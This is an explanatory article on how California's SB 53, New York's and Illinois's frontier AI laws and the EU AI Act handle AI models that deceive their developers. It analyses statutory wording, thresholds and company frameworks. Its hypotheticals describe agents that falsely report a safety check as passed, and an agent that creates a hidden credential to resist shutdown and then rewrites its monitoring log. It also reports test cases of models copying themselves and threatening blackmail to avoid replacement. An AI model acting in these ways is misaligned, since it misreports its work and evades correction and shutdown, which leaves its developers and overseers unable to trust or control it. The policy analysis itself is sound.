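# Frontier AI laws on models that deceive their developers and overseers

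## What does it mean for a law to target deception by the model?

Frontier AI laws bind the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. California enacted one in 2025, New York and Illinois followed, and comparable duties have applied in the European Union since August 2025 under its AI Act. Most of their provisions cover safety plans, testing and disclosure, but a few lines cover the possibility that a model deceives the people who build or supervise it. The three state laws require companies to report one form of such deception. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats deception as a possible cause of losing control over a model.

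Suppose an engineer tells a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software with little supervision) to change a hospital's scheduling system and run a safety check before it finishes. The agent skips the check, then tells the engineer that the check ran and passed. The engineer releases the change.

People use the phrase "AI deception" for at least four situations:

- Someone does not realise that they are talking to a machine, or that a machine made the picture in front of them.
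- A company makes false claims about its model, for instance about how thoroughly it tested it.
- A person uses a model to deceive others, as a fraudster does with a cloned voice.
- The model itself leads someone to a false belief, without anyone having told it to.

Only deception by the model itself fits the engineer's case. The engineer knows that the agent is software, the company that trained it has made no claims about this check, and nobody is using the agent to cheat the hospital.

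### A labelled model can still lie

Labelling rules are meant for people who do not know they are dealing with a machine. The AI Act's version, reproduced in full in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text, and professional users who generate deepfakes must disclose them. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, these duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for marking the output of systems already on the market.

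California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which people use for company and conversation. According to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws, the operator must give clear and conspicuous notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human.

Under the European rule, the coding agent's code needs no mark, because the European Commission places source code outside the marking duty. The agent's closing message might carry a mark, which would accurately show that a machine wrote the false sentence in it, though the engineer already knows that the agent is an AI. The Commission says the notice is meant to let people calibrate their trust. A label does give readers some reason for general caution, but it does not help them find the one untrue line in a long and mostly accurate report.

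A California bill, AB 410, goes a little further by regulating what a bot may say. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a bot would have to answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is a bot, and could not try to mislead anyone about that. The duty of truthfulness covers only this one fact. LegiList's *AB 410* (2025) showed the bill in committee in August 2025.

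Rules against using machines to deceive people depend on the human's state of mind. California, for example, already prohibits using a bot with intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the message and so sell them something or influence their vote. A person who discloses the bot does not violate this law, even if the bot then says something false, though ordinary fraud law may still apply.

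The frontier laws themselves apply to companies that misdescribe their models. The statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The largest developers also may not misstate their compliance with their own safety plans. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. New York and Illinois have the same ban. The ban covers the company's own statements, so a company could comply fully even if its coding agent misreported half of its checks.

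### Deception, error and hallucination

Researchers generally use "deception" to mean behaviour by a model that leads someone to a false belief and serves the model's task or goal. *AI Deception*, a 2024 survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues, gives a widely used definition, which is the systematic production of false beliefs in others, in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This excludes single slips, because the behaviour must be systematic, and honest mistakes, because it must pursue another outcome.

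The agent's sentence about the check could have different causes. The testing tool may have crashed but returned a code that meant success, and the agent passed the result on. That is a plain error, because the agent's evidence was misleading. Or the agent may have produced the sentence because reports of finished work in its training text so often end with one like it. Researchers call this hallucination, meaning fluent content with no basis in fact, and the falsehood gains the model nothing in particular. In a third case, which is deception, the agent's working notes record that the check kept failing, that the agent dropped it, and that it reported a pass because an honest report would have left the task incomplete.

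The engineer sees the same words in each case. Telling the cases apart requires the agent's working record, or many reruns of the task under varied conditions. If the false report appears mainly when the check fails, and disappears when the engineer can see the test log, hallucination becomes a poor explanation. This matters for any law that covers deception but not error, because the company that trained the model is usually best placed to gather this evidence.

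A model may report success whenever a task ends because training consistently rewarded such reports, with no plan to deceive in its notes. Whether this is deception depends on whether deception requires intent, and researchers disagree about that.

In everyday speech, to deceive someone is to mislead them on purpose. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt, 2023) keeps that requirement and tries to make it testable. It says an agent deceives when it intentionally causes someone to believe something false that the agent does not itself believe. The paper defines both belief and intention by behaviour, so the test does not depend on whether the model has experiences. Roughly, an agent believes something if it acts as though that thing were true. It intends an effect if bringing about that effect is part of its reason for acting, so that it would have acted differently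 had the effect been certain anyway. The test for the coding agent is whether it would still have written the false line if the engineer would have believed in the check regardless.

Park and colleagues set intent aside and looked for regular patterns of behaviour that produce false beliefs in others. They took no position on whether the system literally has beliefs or goals. This approach has good practical reasons behind it. Nobody can yet read a model's intentions reliably, and the engineer is no better off if the agent misled them unintentionally. If a law strictly required intent, every developer could also argue that the model did not mean to deceive.

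One reason to keep intent in the definition is to avoid false alarms. Without it, a category meant for deception can fill up with errors caused by skewed training data, and words like "lie" encourage readers to imagine that the model is scheming when it has only learned a bad habit. Intent also helps predict behaviour. A model that misleads people to get round an obstacle may well do so again when the obstacle is a safety control, whereas a model that merely gets things wrong has no special tendency to do so there. For legal purposes, the behavioural test of intent looks like the better compromise, because courts also infer people's purposes from their conduct. Its weakness is that it needs repeated trials, which a single real incident does not provide.

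California's SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques", the phrase on which its reporting duty depends, though it defines twelve other terms.

### Why lawmakers connect deception with loss of control

"Loss of control" is missing from the same list, though the phrase appears elsewhere in the statute. It commonly means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

Deception matters because it undermines oversight. A developer tests a model before release, monitors it in use, and reads what it reports about its own work. When something looks wrong, the developer can retrain the model, restrict it or switch it off, but only if someone notices the problem. If the model can falsify the test results, logs or reports, the developer sees no reason to use these remedies, even though they still work. A deceptive model could therefore keep operating and gain wider access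 for as long as the developer believed the false information.

SB 53 reflects this reasoning. The legislature's findings list loss of control, along with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, as a possible source of catastrophe. The act defines its central term, catastrophic risk, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only listed kinds of incident count, and one of them is a model evading the control of its developer or user. The largest developers must also explain how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. In Europe, signatories of the Code of Practice must always assess the risk of loss of control, according to Georgetown University's research centre CSET (2025).

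Deception and loss of control can each occur without the other. The coding agent deceived the engineer, but anyone in the building could have switched it off. A model might also copy itself to a server beyond its developer's reach without hiding anything. The state laws concentrate on cases where the two overlap and deceiving the developer makes a catastrophe more likely. They leave most ordinary dishonesty (false statements in everyday use, with no catastrophic stakes) to other law.

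How much weight the overlap deserves is debatable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, acknowledged that experts disagree about how likely the severe risks are. It still favoured systems for reporting adverse events, arguing that even well-designed safety policies will not prevent every bad outcome and that governments need to learn what happens in practice. That argument does not depend on a high estimate of the risk, and it supports a reporting duty more strongly than a prohibition.

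### The provisions and their thresholds

These laws place every duty on companies, because a model cannot obey a statute or pay a fine. Companies must report, assess and publish, but none of the laws makes it an offence for a model to deceive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes California's act as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use largely the same terms.

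New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed that state's act on 6 July, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Illinois act's safety-plan and audit duties start a year after its other provisions, according to both Wilson Sonsini and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

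| Law | Whom it binds | Effective date | Reporting, assessment, publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | 1 January 2026 | Reporting of critical safety incidents; for large developers, risk assessment and publication of a safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 1 January 2027 | The same |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The same | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 | The same, with a yearly independent audit of large developers |
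| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; the Code is voluntary | Reporting of serious incidents; risk assessment; limited publication under the Code |

The state laws require developers to report four kinds of event, called "critical safety incidents," and one of these is a model deceiving its developer. The AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

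A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. In all three states, a frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data, for general output, and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to reach that threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

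A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about a new model. Only large ones must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. In New York and Illinois, only large frontier developers face penalties for failing to report, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one.

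CSET puts the EU's threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, so a model between the two can be subject to European requirements but not American ones.

The computing power used to train a model is a crude basis for deciding whether to watch it for deception, because a model far below the threshold can misreport a safety check just as well as one above it. Its advantage is administrative, since a company can estimate the figure before training starts. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider how early, simply and verifiably a company can tell whether they cover it. A threshold based on a model's tendency to deceive would meet all three criteria poorly, since nobody could measure that tendency until the model existed. Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds often imperfect but necessary, and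 urged lawmakers to keep the ability to revise them. California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

The definitions also depend on who trained the model. Many coding agents are products that one firm builds on another firm's model. If a small software company had built the hospital's agent this way, these laws would not require it to report the deception to the state, however serious. The underlying model's developer would have that duty, but might never hear about the skipped check.

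## When does California's law require a deceptive model to be reported?

Even if a frontier developer had built the hospital's coding agent itself, California would probably never have heard about the skipped check. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) limits the duty to report to four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces.)
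- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- People lose control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test built to bring out such behaviour, and the way it does so demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk.

The last item, the deception clause, is the only one that can apply before anyone comes to harm. Suppose a model copies itself to a rented server and sits unused. People have lost control of it, but nobody is dead or injured, so the developer must report the incident only if the model also deceived the developer in the process. The difference looks deliberate. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), late amendments limited some kinds of incident to events that cause actual harm but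 did not add that condition to the deception clause.

### What the model must do

A report is due only if every part of the clause is met, and nearly every part can be read narrowly or broadly. Under a line near the end of the act, in AGORA's copy of the full text, courts must construe the act liberally to give effect to its purposes, which favours the broad readings. According to the legislature's findings, one of those purposes is timely reporting, so that the government can respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. A court can use this only to choose between meanings the text allows.

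The act does not define "deceptive techniques", so a company could take the phrase to mean lies, which are false statements or records the model produces to be believed. The phrase could also cover concealment, which need not involve stating anything false. A model might delete entries from its log, split a forbidden task into steps too small to set off an alarm, or phrase its reasoning so that a monitor misses the point. Concealment seems to fit the wording, because "techniques" suggests methods, and hiding things is a common method of deceiving people. Ordinary error falls outside the clause under either reading, because the technique must be meant to subvert the developer's oversight.

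The clause also does not require the model to act on its own initiative. If a criminal tells a model to disguise hacking instructions so that the developer's misuse filters will not recognise them, and the model does so, it uses a deceptive technique to defeat the developer's monitoring. The wording also covers this kind of deception, although developers would probably prefer to treat it as ordinary misuse and legislators may have been thinking only of models that deceive on their own initiative.

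The deception must be "against the frontier developer", so deceiving a customer, an outside auditor or a government tester is not enough. The definition of catastrophic risk supports this limit. It refers to a model evading the control of its "frontier developer or user", so legislators presumably left "or user" out of the deception clause on purpose. The clause could still cover some deception by models working for customers, because developers often monitor traffic from customers' accounts and a model could deceive its developer by evading that monitoring.

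It is also unclear whether a model deceives a developer if it fools only the developer's software. Programs do much of the monitoring of AI agents, and some are models that read an agent's actions and flag suspicious ones. If the clause applied only when a human employee ended up with a false belief, a developer that automated more of its oversight would have less to report. That strange result is a good reason to treat the developer's monitoring systems as part of the developer.

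In the next phrase, "to subvert the controls or monitoring", the word "to" describes an aim, so a failed attempt should count. A company might argue that nothing has been subverted until the control fails, but that reading would suit a rule about damage better than one meant to give early warning.

"Controls or monitoring" is less clear. It might mean only security measures, such as access permissions, isolated test environments, logs and automated alarms. Or it might include everything a developer relies on to supervise a model, including code review and the agent's own progress reports. An agent inside the company that falsely tells a researcher it ran a test has defeated the researcher's monitoring only if reading those reports counts as monitoring. Under the broad meaning, only the clause's final condition, about catastrophic risk, would keep trivial cases from having to be reported.

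The evaluation exclusion covers deception that happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Reading it to cover everything in a test environment would give the last five words no effect. If a model falsifies records during a test of its coding skill, the exclusion should not apply, because the test was not designed to elicit deception. The exclusion should not apply to deception during training either, because training is not an evaluation.

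The phrase "this behavior" is also imprecise. Some tests are designed to elicit rule-breaking, for instance by leaving a password within the model's reach. If the model uses the password and then lies about it, the test has also produced deception that the designers did not set out to elicit. Whether the exclusion covers the lie depends on how closely the behaviour has to match the test's design. The exclusion protects deliberate research from a reporting burden, but it also reduces the evidence that reaches the state.

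### Catastrophic risk, and whether the clause is circular

Finally, the deception must happen "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk has two halves in the act, the scale of harm set out earlier (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) and a kind of conduct. The model's part in the incident must be one of the following:

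- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law does not count the risk from information that people could find in much the same form somewhere other than a foundation model, the risk from lawful federal government activity, or harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares is also not property damage, according to AGORA's copy of the law. If news of an escaped model cut its developer's market value by $5 billion, that loss alone would not reach the threshold.

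The deception clause looks circular because the list of conduct includes evading control. A model that deceives its developer to get past monitoring is evading its developer's control, at least to some degree. If that were enough to demonstrate catastrophic risk, every deception that met the other conditions would be reportable, and the final phrase would add nothing. Courts usually avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant.

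Evasion satisfies only the half of the definition about conduct, so the developer still has to ask whether it could foreseeably contribute to harm on the scale set by the statute. Listing "evading the control" does make the last condition easier to meet, because nobody has to show that the model was also building a weapon or attacking a power grid. The fact that the model got past its monitors may have to serve as evidence both that it evaded control and that a disaster has become more likely.

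A risk can rise today because of what people learn about a model today, even if the harm would come later. A company that demanded a specific path from this deception to 50 casualties would be reading the clause as if it covered only disasters already under way. The act has separate items for harm that has already happened.

The act is much less clear about how large an increase must be to count as "material". It gives neither a figure nor a baseline. Suppose a developer estimated a one-in-a-million yearly chance that an escaped model would cause such a disaster, then raised the estimate to one in ten thousand after finding a deception. A hundredfold increase sounds material. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if it is itself "foreseeable and material", so the developer could argue that one in ten thousand is still too small to be material and that there was therefore no catastrophic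 risk to increase.

The most workable test is probably whether the incident would make a careful developer revise its assessment of catastrophic risk by more than a trivial amount. This test fits the law's wording, and large developers have to make such assessments anyway. But it leaves the decision to the company, which has a reason to prefer a lower estimate.

### A falsified log

Suppose a frontier developer uses one of its unreleased models as an agent to manage training jobs on its own computing cluster. A separate program reads the agent's activity log and alerts staff to anything unusual. The agent creates an administrator's credential that would let its jobs keep running after staff tried to stop them, then rewrites the log entry to look like a routine password renewal. Three days later, an engineer compares the log with the cluster's own records and finds the mismatch. The agent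 has not used the credential, and nobody has been hurt.

The developer must report this. The false entry is deceptive even if "deceptive techniques" covers only lies. The log is part of the developer's monitoring, and rewriting it had no evident purpose except to mislead the monitor. The agent was doing real work at the time. It had also given itself a way to resist shutdown on the machines where the company trains its models, and had hidden this from the people who could remove it. A developer that did not revise its risk assessment after that would need to justify the decision.

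Changing one fact at a time gives different answers:

| Changed fact | Report due? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works for a customer and falsifies the customer's log | Probably not | The deception is not against the developer |
| It happens in a test built to see whether the model falsifies logs | No | The evaluation exclusion applies |
| It happens in a test of coding skill, or in training | Probably yes | Nobody designed the exercise to elicit deception |
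| The agent hides only that a job ran ten minutes over its time limit | Probably not | Little sign of increased catastrophic risk |
| The monitor spots the false entry at once | Probably yes | The agent's aim was to subvert monitoring |
| A software fault writes the false entry | No | The model used no deceptive technique |

If the customer runs an electricity network, a credential hidden there could endanger far more people than one hidden on a research cluster. Oddly, the developer would not have to report it unless the agent had also got past the developer's own monitoring or serious harm had followed. Legislators may have assumed that developers see the most dangerous behaviour first, inside their own companies. That is often true, but less often once customers give agents wide access to their systems.

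The job that ran ten minutes over is a closer call than the table suggests. The agent used the same technique, and the developer now knows that its model will falsify a log to avoid trouble, which is evidence about what the model might do with more at stake. But if every falsified log demonstrated catastrophic risk, the final condition would again exclude nothing. A single trivial case probably falls short. Repeated cases, or one case in a model that controls important systems, would be harder to dismiss.

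State officials appear to apply a high threshold. At a hearing in August 2026, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

### Deadlines, secrecy and penalties

A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, regardless of when it happened. If the engineer finds the false log on 4 March, the report is due by 19 March. But the act refers to discovering "the critical safety incident", so a company might claim that it had discovered only an odd log entry until its experts finished assessing the risk. If they finished on 1 April, the deadline would move to 16 April. Counting from the engineer's discovery is the better reading, because the act lets developers file an amended report when they learn more,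 which suggests that they aren't meant to wait until they know everything.

If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. An imminent risk of property damage, however large, does not trigger this deadline. The unused credential probably would not trigger it either, unless the cluster controlled something that could hurt people.

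The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must provide a reporting form that covers the date of the event, why it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The list does not include logs, transcripts or the record of the model's reasoning, which officials would need to tell deception from error. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the office's online portal, where members of the public can also submit reports in confidence. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. The act does not expressly let the office demand a company's internal records.

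*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, lists how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make. It also calls for the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The two problems are connected for the deception clause because officials can hardly rank an incident by seriousness from a paragraph written by the company whose model caused it.

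The public will see very little of these reports because the act, according to AGORA's copy, exempts them from California's public records law. The legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. CalMatters (2025) said the act's transparency measures stop short of full public visibility. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may share reports with the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security.

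The office must also send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the first due date as 1 January 2027. Few companies train models this large, so there may be very few incidents. In that case the office would have trouble describing a falsified log in useful detail without revealing which company it came from.

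A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to recover it. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty section does not cover them.

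The risk of discovery may matter more to a company than the fine, and that risk is low when the deception happens inside the company. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A rewritten log may be visible only to a handful of engineers, whereas a stolen weapon design or a mass cyberattack has victims who would notice it.

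Those engineers have some protection. A developer may not retaliate against an employee who manages the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the attorney general or a federal authority that the company has broken the act, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it has. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates on the investigation. The whistleblower chapter has its own version of the deception clause, which covers foundation models of any size, so an employee whose job is to manage deception by a smaller model can qualify for protection even though the developer would have no duty to report that deception. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in other jobs.

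### The duty to plan for a model that circumvents oversight

SB 53's second provision on deceptive models requires large frontier developers to cover, in their published frameworks, the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the provision to growing concern that advanced systems may evade their safety controls. Internal use matters because a company may run a model on its own systems for weeks or months before the public sees it, often giving it wider access than any customer would.

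This duty is broader than the deception clause in some ways. An agent that openly switches off its monitor has circumvented oversight without deceiving anyone, and the framework must address that possibility. The duty also has no exclusion for evaluations, so a company can use test results as evidence of the risk. It is narrower in that it covers only the company's internal use and applies only to large developers.

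The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but does not prescribe how well they must do so. The act sets no standard for the explanation, so a company could comply with a few general sentences.

Once it has published them, however, it must follow them, and breaking its own framework carries the same penalty of up to $1 million as failing to report. This gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. "We monitor internal agents as appropriate" is almost impossible to break, whereas "a person reviews every action that changes an agent's permissions" could lead to a lawsuit after a single lapse. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It may black out passages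 to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

Large developers must send their summaries of internal-use risk to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate to the office. The summaries are confidential, and the office must limit access to staff who need to know. They could help officials much more than incident reports, because a company might describe a model's growing tendency to evade monitoring before any single case qualified as an incident. However, the company writes both the summary and the assessment behind it.

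### What companies have published

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May in response to both California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework lists model deception as a possible cause of loss of control and sorts models into three tiers. A model in the lowest tier deceives only in narrow situations, after heavy prompting. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade detection across several kinds of test, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the working notes it writes before it answers). In the highest tier, monitoring can no longer reliably detect evasion of human control or rule it out.

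These tiers mostly describe what a model is able to do. The credential-hiding agent would be worrying because of what it did, and a model could do the same while being far from able to evade monitors reliably. The highest tier is also hard to apply in practice, because the developer would have to recognise a model whose evasion its monitors cannot reliably detect. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, apart from the parts about AI improving itself, and does not tie particular safeguards to each tier.

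OpenAI commits itself to little on internal use, the subject of California's provision. Its assessment process applies to models it has released and, "in some cases", to models it uses internally, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. It does not specify which cases. It gives more detail about incidents, which it may detect through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff triage and investigate them, then decide whether the law requires a report. OpenAI does not explain in the framework how it interprets "deceptive techniques" or "materially increased", so outsiders cannot tell how it would classify a falsified log.

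Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. Anthropic says the framework covers AI sabotage, loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons, sets tiers for evaluating models, and describes how the company responds to incidents. The sabotage category is relevant to deception because a model that secretly corrupts its developer's research or monitoring would be circumventing oversight. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a separate document that remains voluntary and may go further than the law.

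Some of Anthropic's most relevant work is voluntary. The company committed to writing sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and published one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) takes sabotage as its first threat model and examines training incentives and alignment test results, which bear on what a model is inclined to do as well as what it can do. But California's penalty for failing to follow a framework does not clearly apply to commitments that appear only in the voluntary policy, so Anthropic could drop the reports without necessarily breaching the act.

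The legal frameworks do seem to have changed what companies write down. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed the dangers that twelve companies' safety policies covered just before California's duty took effect. OpenAI's policy covered biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and Anthropic's was similar. Neither covered loss of control, which both companies' compliance frameworks now include. California's law is not the only cause, since the EU's code also requires companies to assess that risk.

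METR found that Google DeepMind already had thresholds for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), and that xAI already treated loss of control as one of its two main categories of risk. Meta's policy covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. A large frontier developer whose published framework covered only those risks would not have met California's requirement to address circumvention of oversight.

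Outsiders can at least compare a company's conduct with its published framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had placed in its "high" category for cybersecurity risk. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was confident it had complied. An outside group would find it much harder to bring a complaint about an unreported deception, because the evidence would be in the company's logs.

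## Where did California's wording come from, and what did New York and Illinois change?

The California Legislature's first frontier AI bill, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), did not mention deception by a model. The bill, which passed both houses in August 2024, would have required developers to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident". The first kind on its list was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Unrequested behavior counted even if the model did not lie or hide anything.

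The other three kinds of incident were the theft, accidental release or escape of a model's weights; a critical failure of technical or administrative controls; and unauthorised use of a model to cause critical harm. All four kinds had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, which broadly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

Suppose an agent on a developer's training cluster switches off the program that monitors it and leaves a plain record of doing so. SB 1047 would have required the developer to report this if it demonstrably raised the risk of a disaster, because nobody had asked the agent to do it and a control had failed. Because the agent deceived nobody, California's current law would require a report only if someone were hurt.

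SB 1047 also set a stricter reporting deadline. A developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about an incident, counted from when it learned of the incident or learned enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one had occurred. The second starting point would have made it hard to delay a report until an internal investigation was over. The bill had no exclusion for behaviour in tests either, though a developer could have argued that a contained test does not increase any risk.

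Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Legislative staff later quoted passages of his veto message in which he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not criticise the definition of an incident in those passages, so the veto does not explain why the next bill defined incidents differently.

### How deception entered the text

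The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. The report warned that sufficiently capable systems "may develop deceptive behaviors to achieve their objectives", including ways to circumvent oversight. It also supported adverse-event reporting. Together, these gave legislators a reason to ask companies about deception, but the report did not specify which deceptions companies should disclose.

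The wording appeared in July, when Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, expanded SB 53. Until then the bill had mainly covered a public computing cluster and whistleblower protections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, set out the new list of critical safety incidents. The fourth item was the current deception clause without its last condition.

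Under the July wording, deception was reportable even if it did not demonstrate any increase in catastrophic risk. For example, an agent falsifying a log to hide that a job ran ten minutes over its limit would have been a reportable incident.

Most of the evidence that legislators had in front of them came from tests. In its later analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described four cases:

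- GPT-4 told a worker it was trying to hire that it was a person with impaired vision, so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out.
- A model due for replacement put its own code on the computer meant for its successor.
- Models that were losing at chess tried to hack the opposing program.
- A version of Claude, told that it would be replaced, indicated that it would blackmail the engineer in charge.

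The committee acknowledged that all four incidents happened in research settings and that experts disagree about the risk from deceptive AI. Few of the four, if any, would have been reportable even under the broad July clause. GPT-4 deceived a hired worker, not its developer, and the chess programs attacked an opponent. The evaluation exclusion would probably have removed the other two, depending on what each test was designed to elicit. Legislators therefore used test results as a warning of what they expected to see later in real use, but asked for reports only of those later events. This policy is coherent, because companies often publish their test results anyway, but it meant that nobody could check the wording against real incidents.

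At the July hearing, Wiener also agreed to add a fifth kind of reportable incident, a model first reaching one of its developer's own thresholds for a dangerous capability or a catastrophic risk. The bill's dangerous capabilities included evading the control of the developer or user, so a company with a threshold for that would have had to tell the state when one of its models became able to escape control, even if the model had not tried to.

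The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, called the July list "tightly defined", but the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups wanted legislators to "eliminate vague triggers". They also said a developer could not report incidents in systems that other companies had built on its model and controlled. Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, called evading human control a highly abstract risk. It warned that companies could be investigated for what a model might enable, and argued that they should answer only for what it had demonstrably done.

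### What the September amendments removed

On 5 September, shortly before the end of the session, Wiener amended the bill again. The changes to the list of incidents were short, but they removed most of the early warnings:

| Kind of incident | July version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or removal of, a model's weights | Reportable without any injury | Only if it "results in death or bodily injury" |
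| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury or property damage | Only "death or bodily injury" |
| Deception of the developer | No condition about risk | "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| First crossing of a danger threshold | Reportable | Deleted |

The list still includes harm that occurs when a catastrophic risk materializes. If a model escaped control and destroyed property without injuring anyone, the incident would now be reportable under that item only if the damage exceeded $1 billion.

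The committee's September analysis lists the new injury requirements among the ways the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", but it does not mention the new ending of the deception clause. It also does not match each change to the group that asked for it, and in the letters it printed, no trade group objects to the deception clause by name. The most likely explanation is that the new ending was a response to the general complaint about vague triggers, though the published analyses do not confirm this.

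Some changes to the definition of catastrophic risk are easier to trace. In July the trade groups objected that the definition covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident, and that it included models that merely "assist in a cyberattack". Both phrases were gone by September.

Those edits also narrowed the deception clause, because its new ending depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. Suppose a model deceives its developer to hide thefts of $10 million from each of 200 companies, or $2 billion in total. Under the July definition, the thefts could have counted as one course of conduct, above the $1 billion threshold. The developer can now argue that they are 200 separate incidents, each far below it. If a model instead deceives its developer to hide that it is helping human hackers, the developer can argue that a cyberattack counts only when the model carries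 it out with no meaningful human oversight. The state would then have to rely on the separate item about evading control.

There is also an argument for the new condition. Agents take so many actions that a duty to report every falsified line could have overwhelmed a small state office with trivial cases. But a regulator can learn from minor cases if they form a pattern, and the September text lets each company discard them one at a time.

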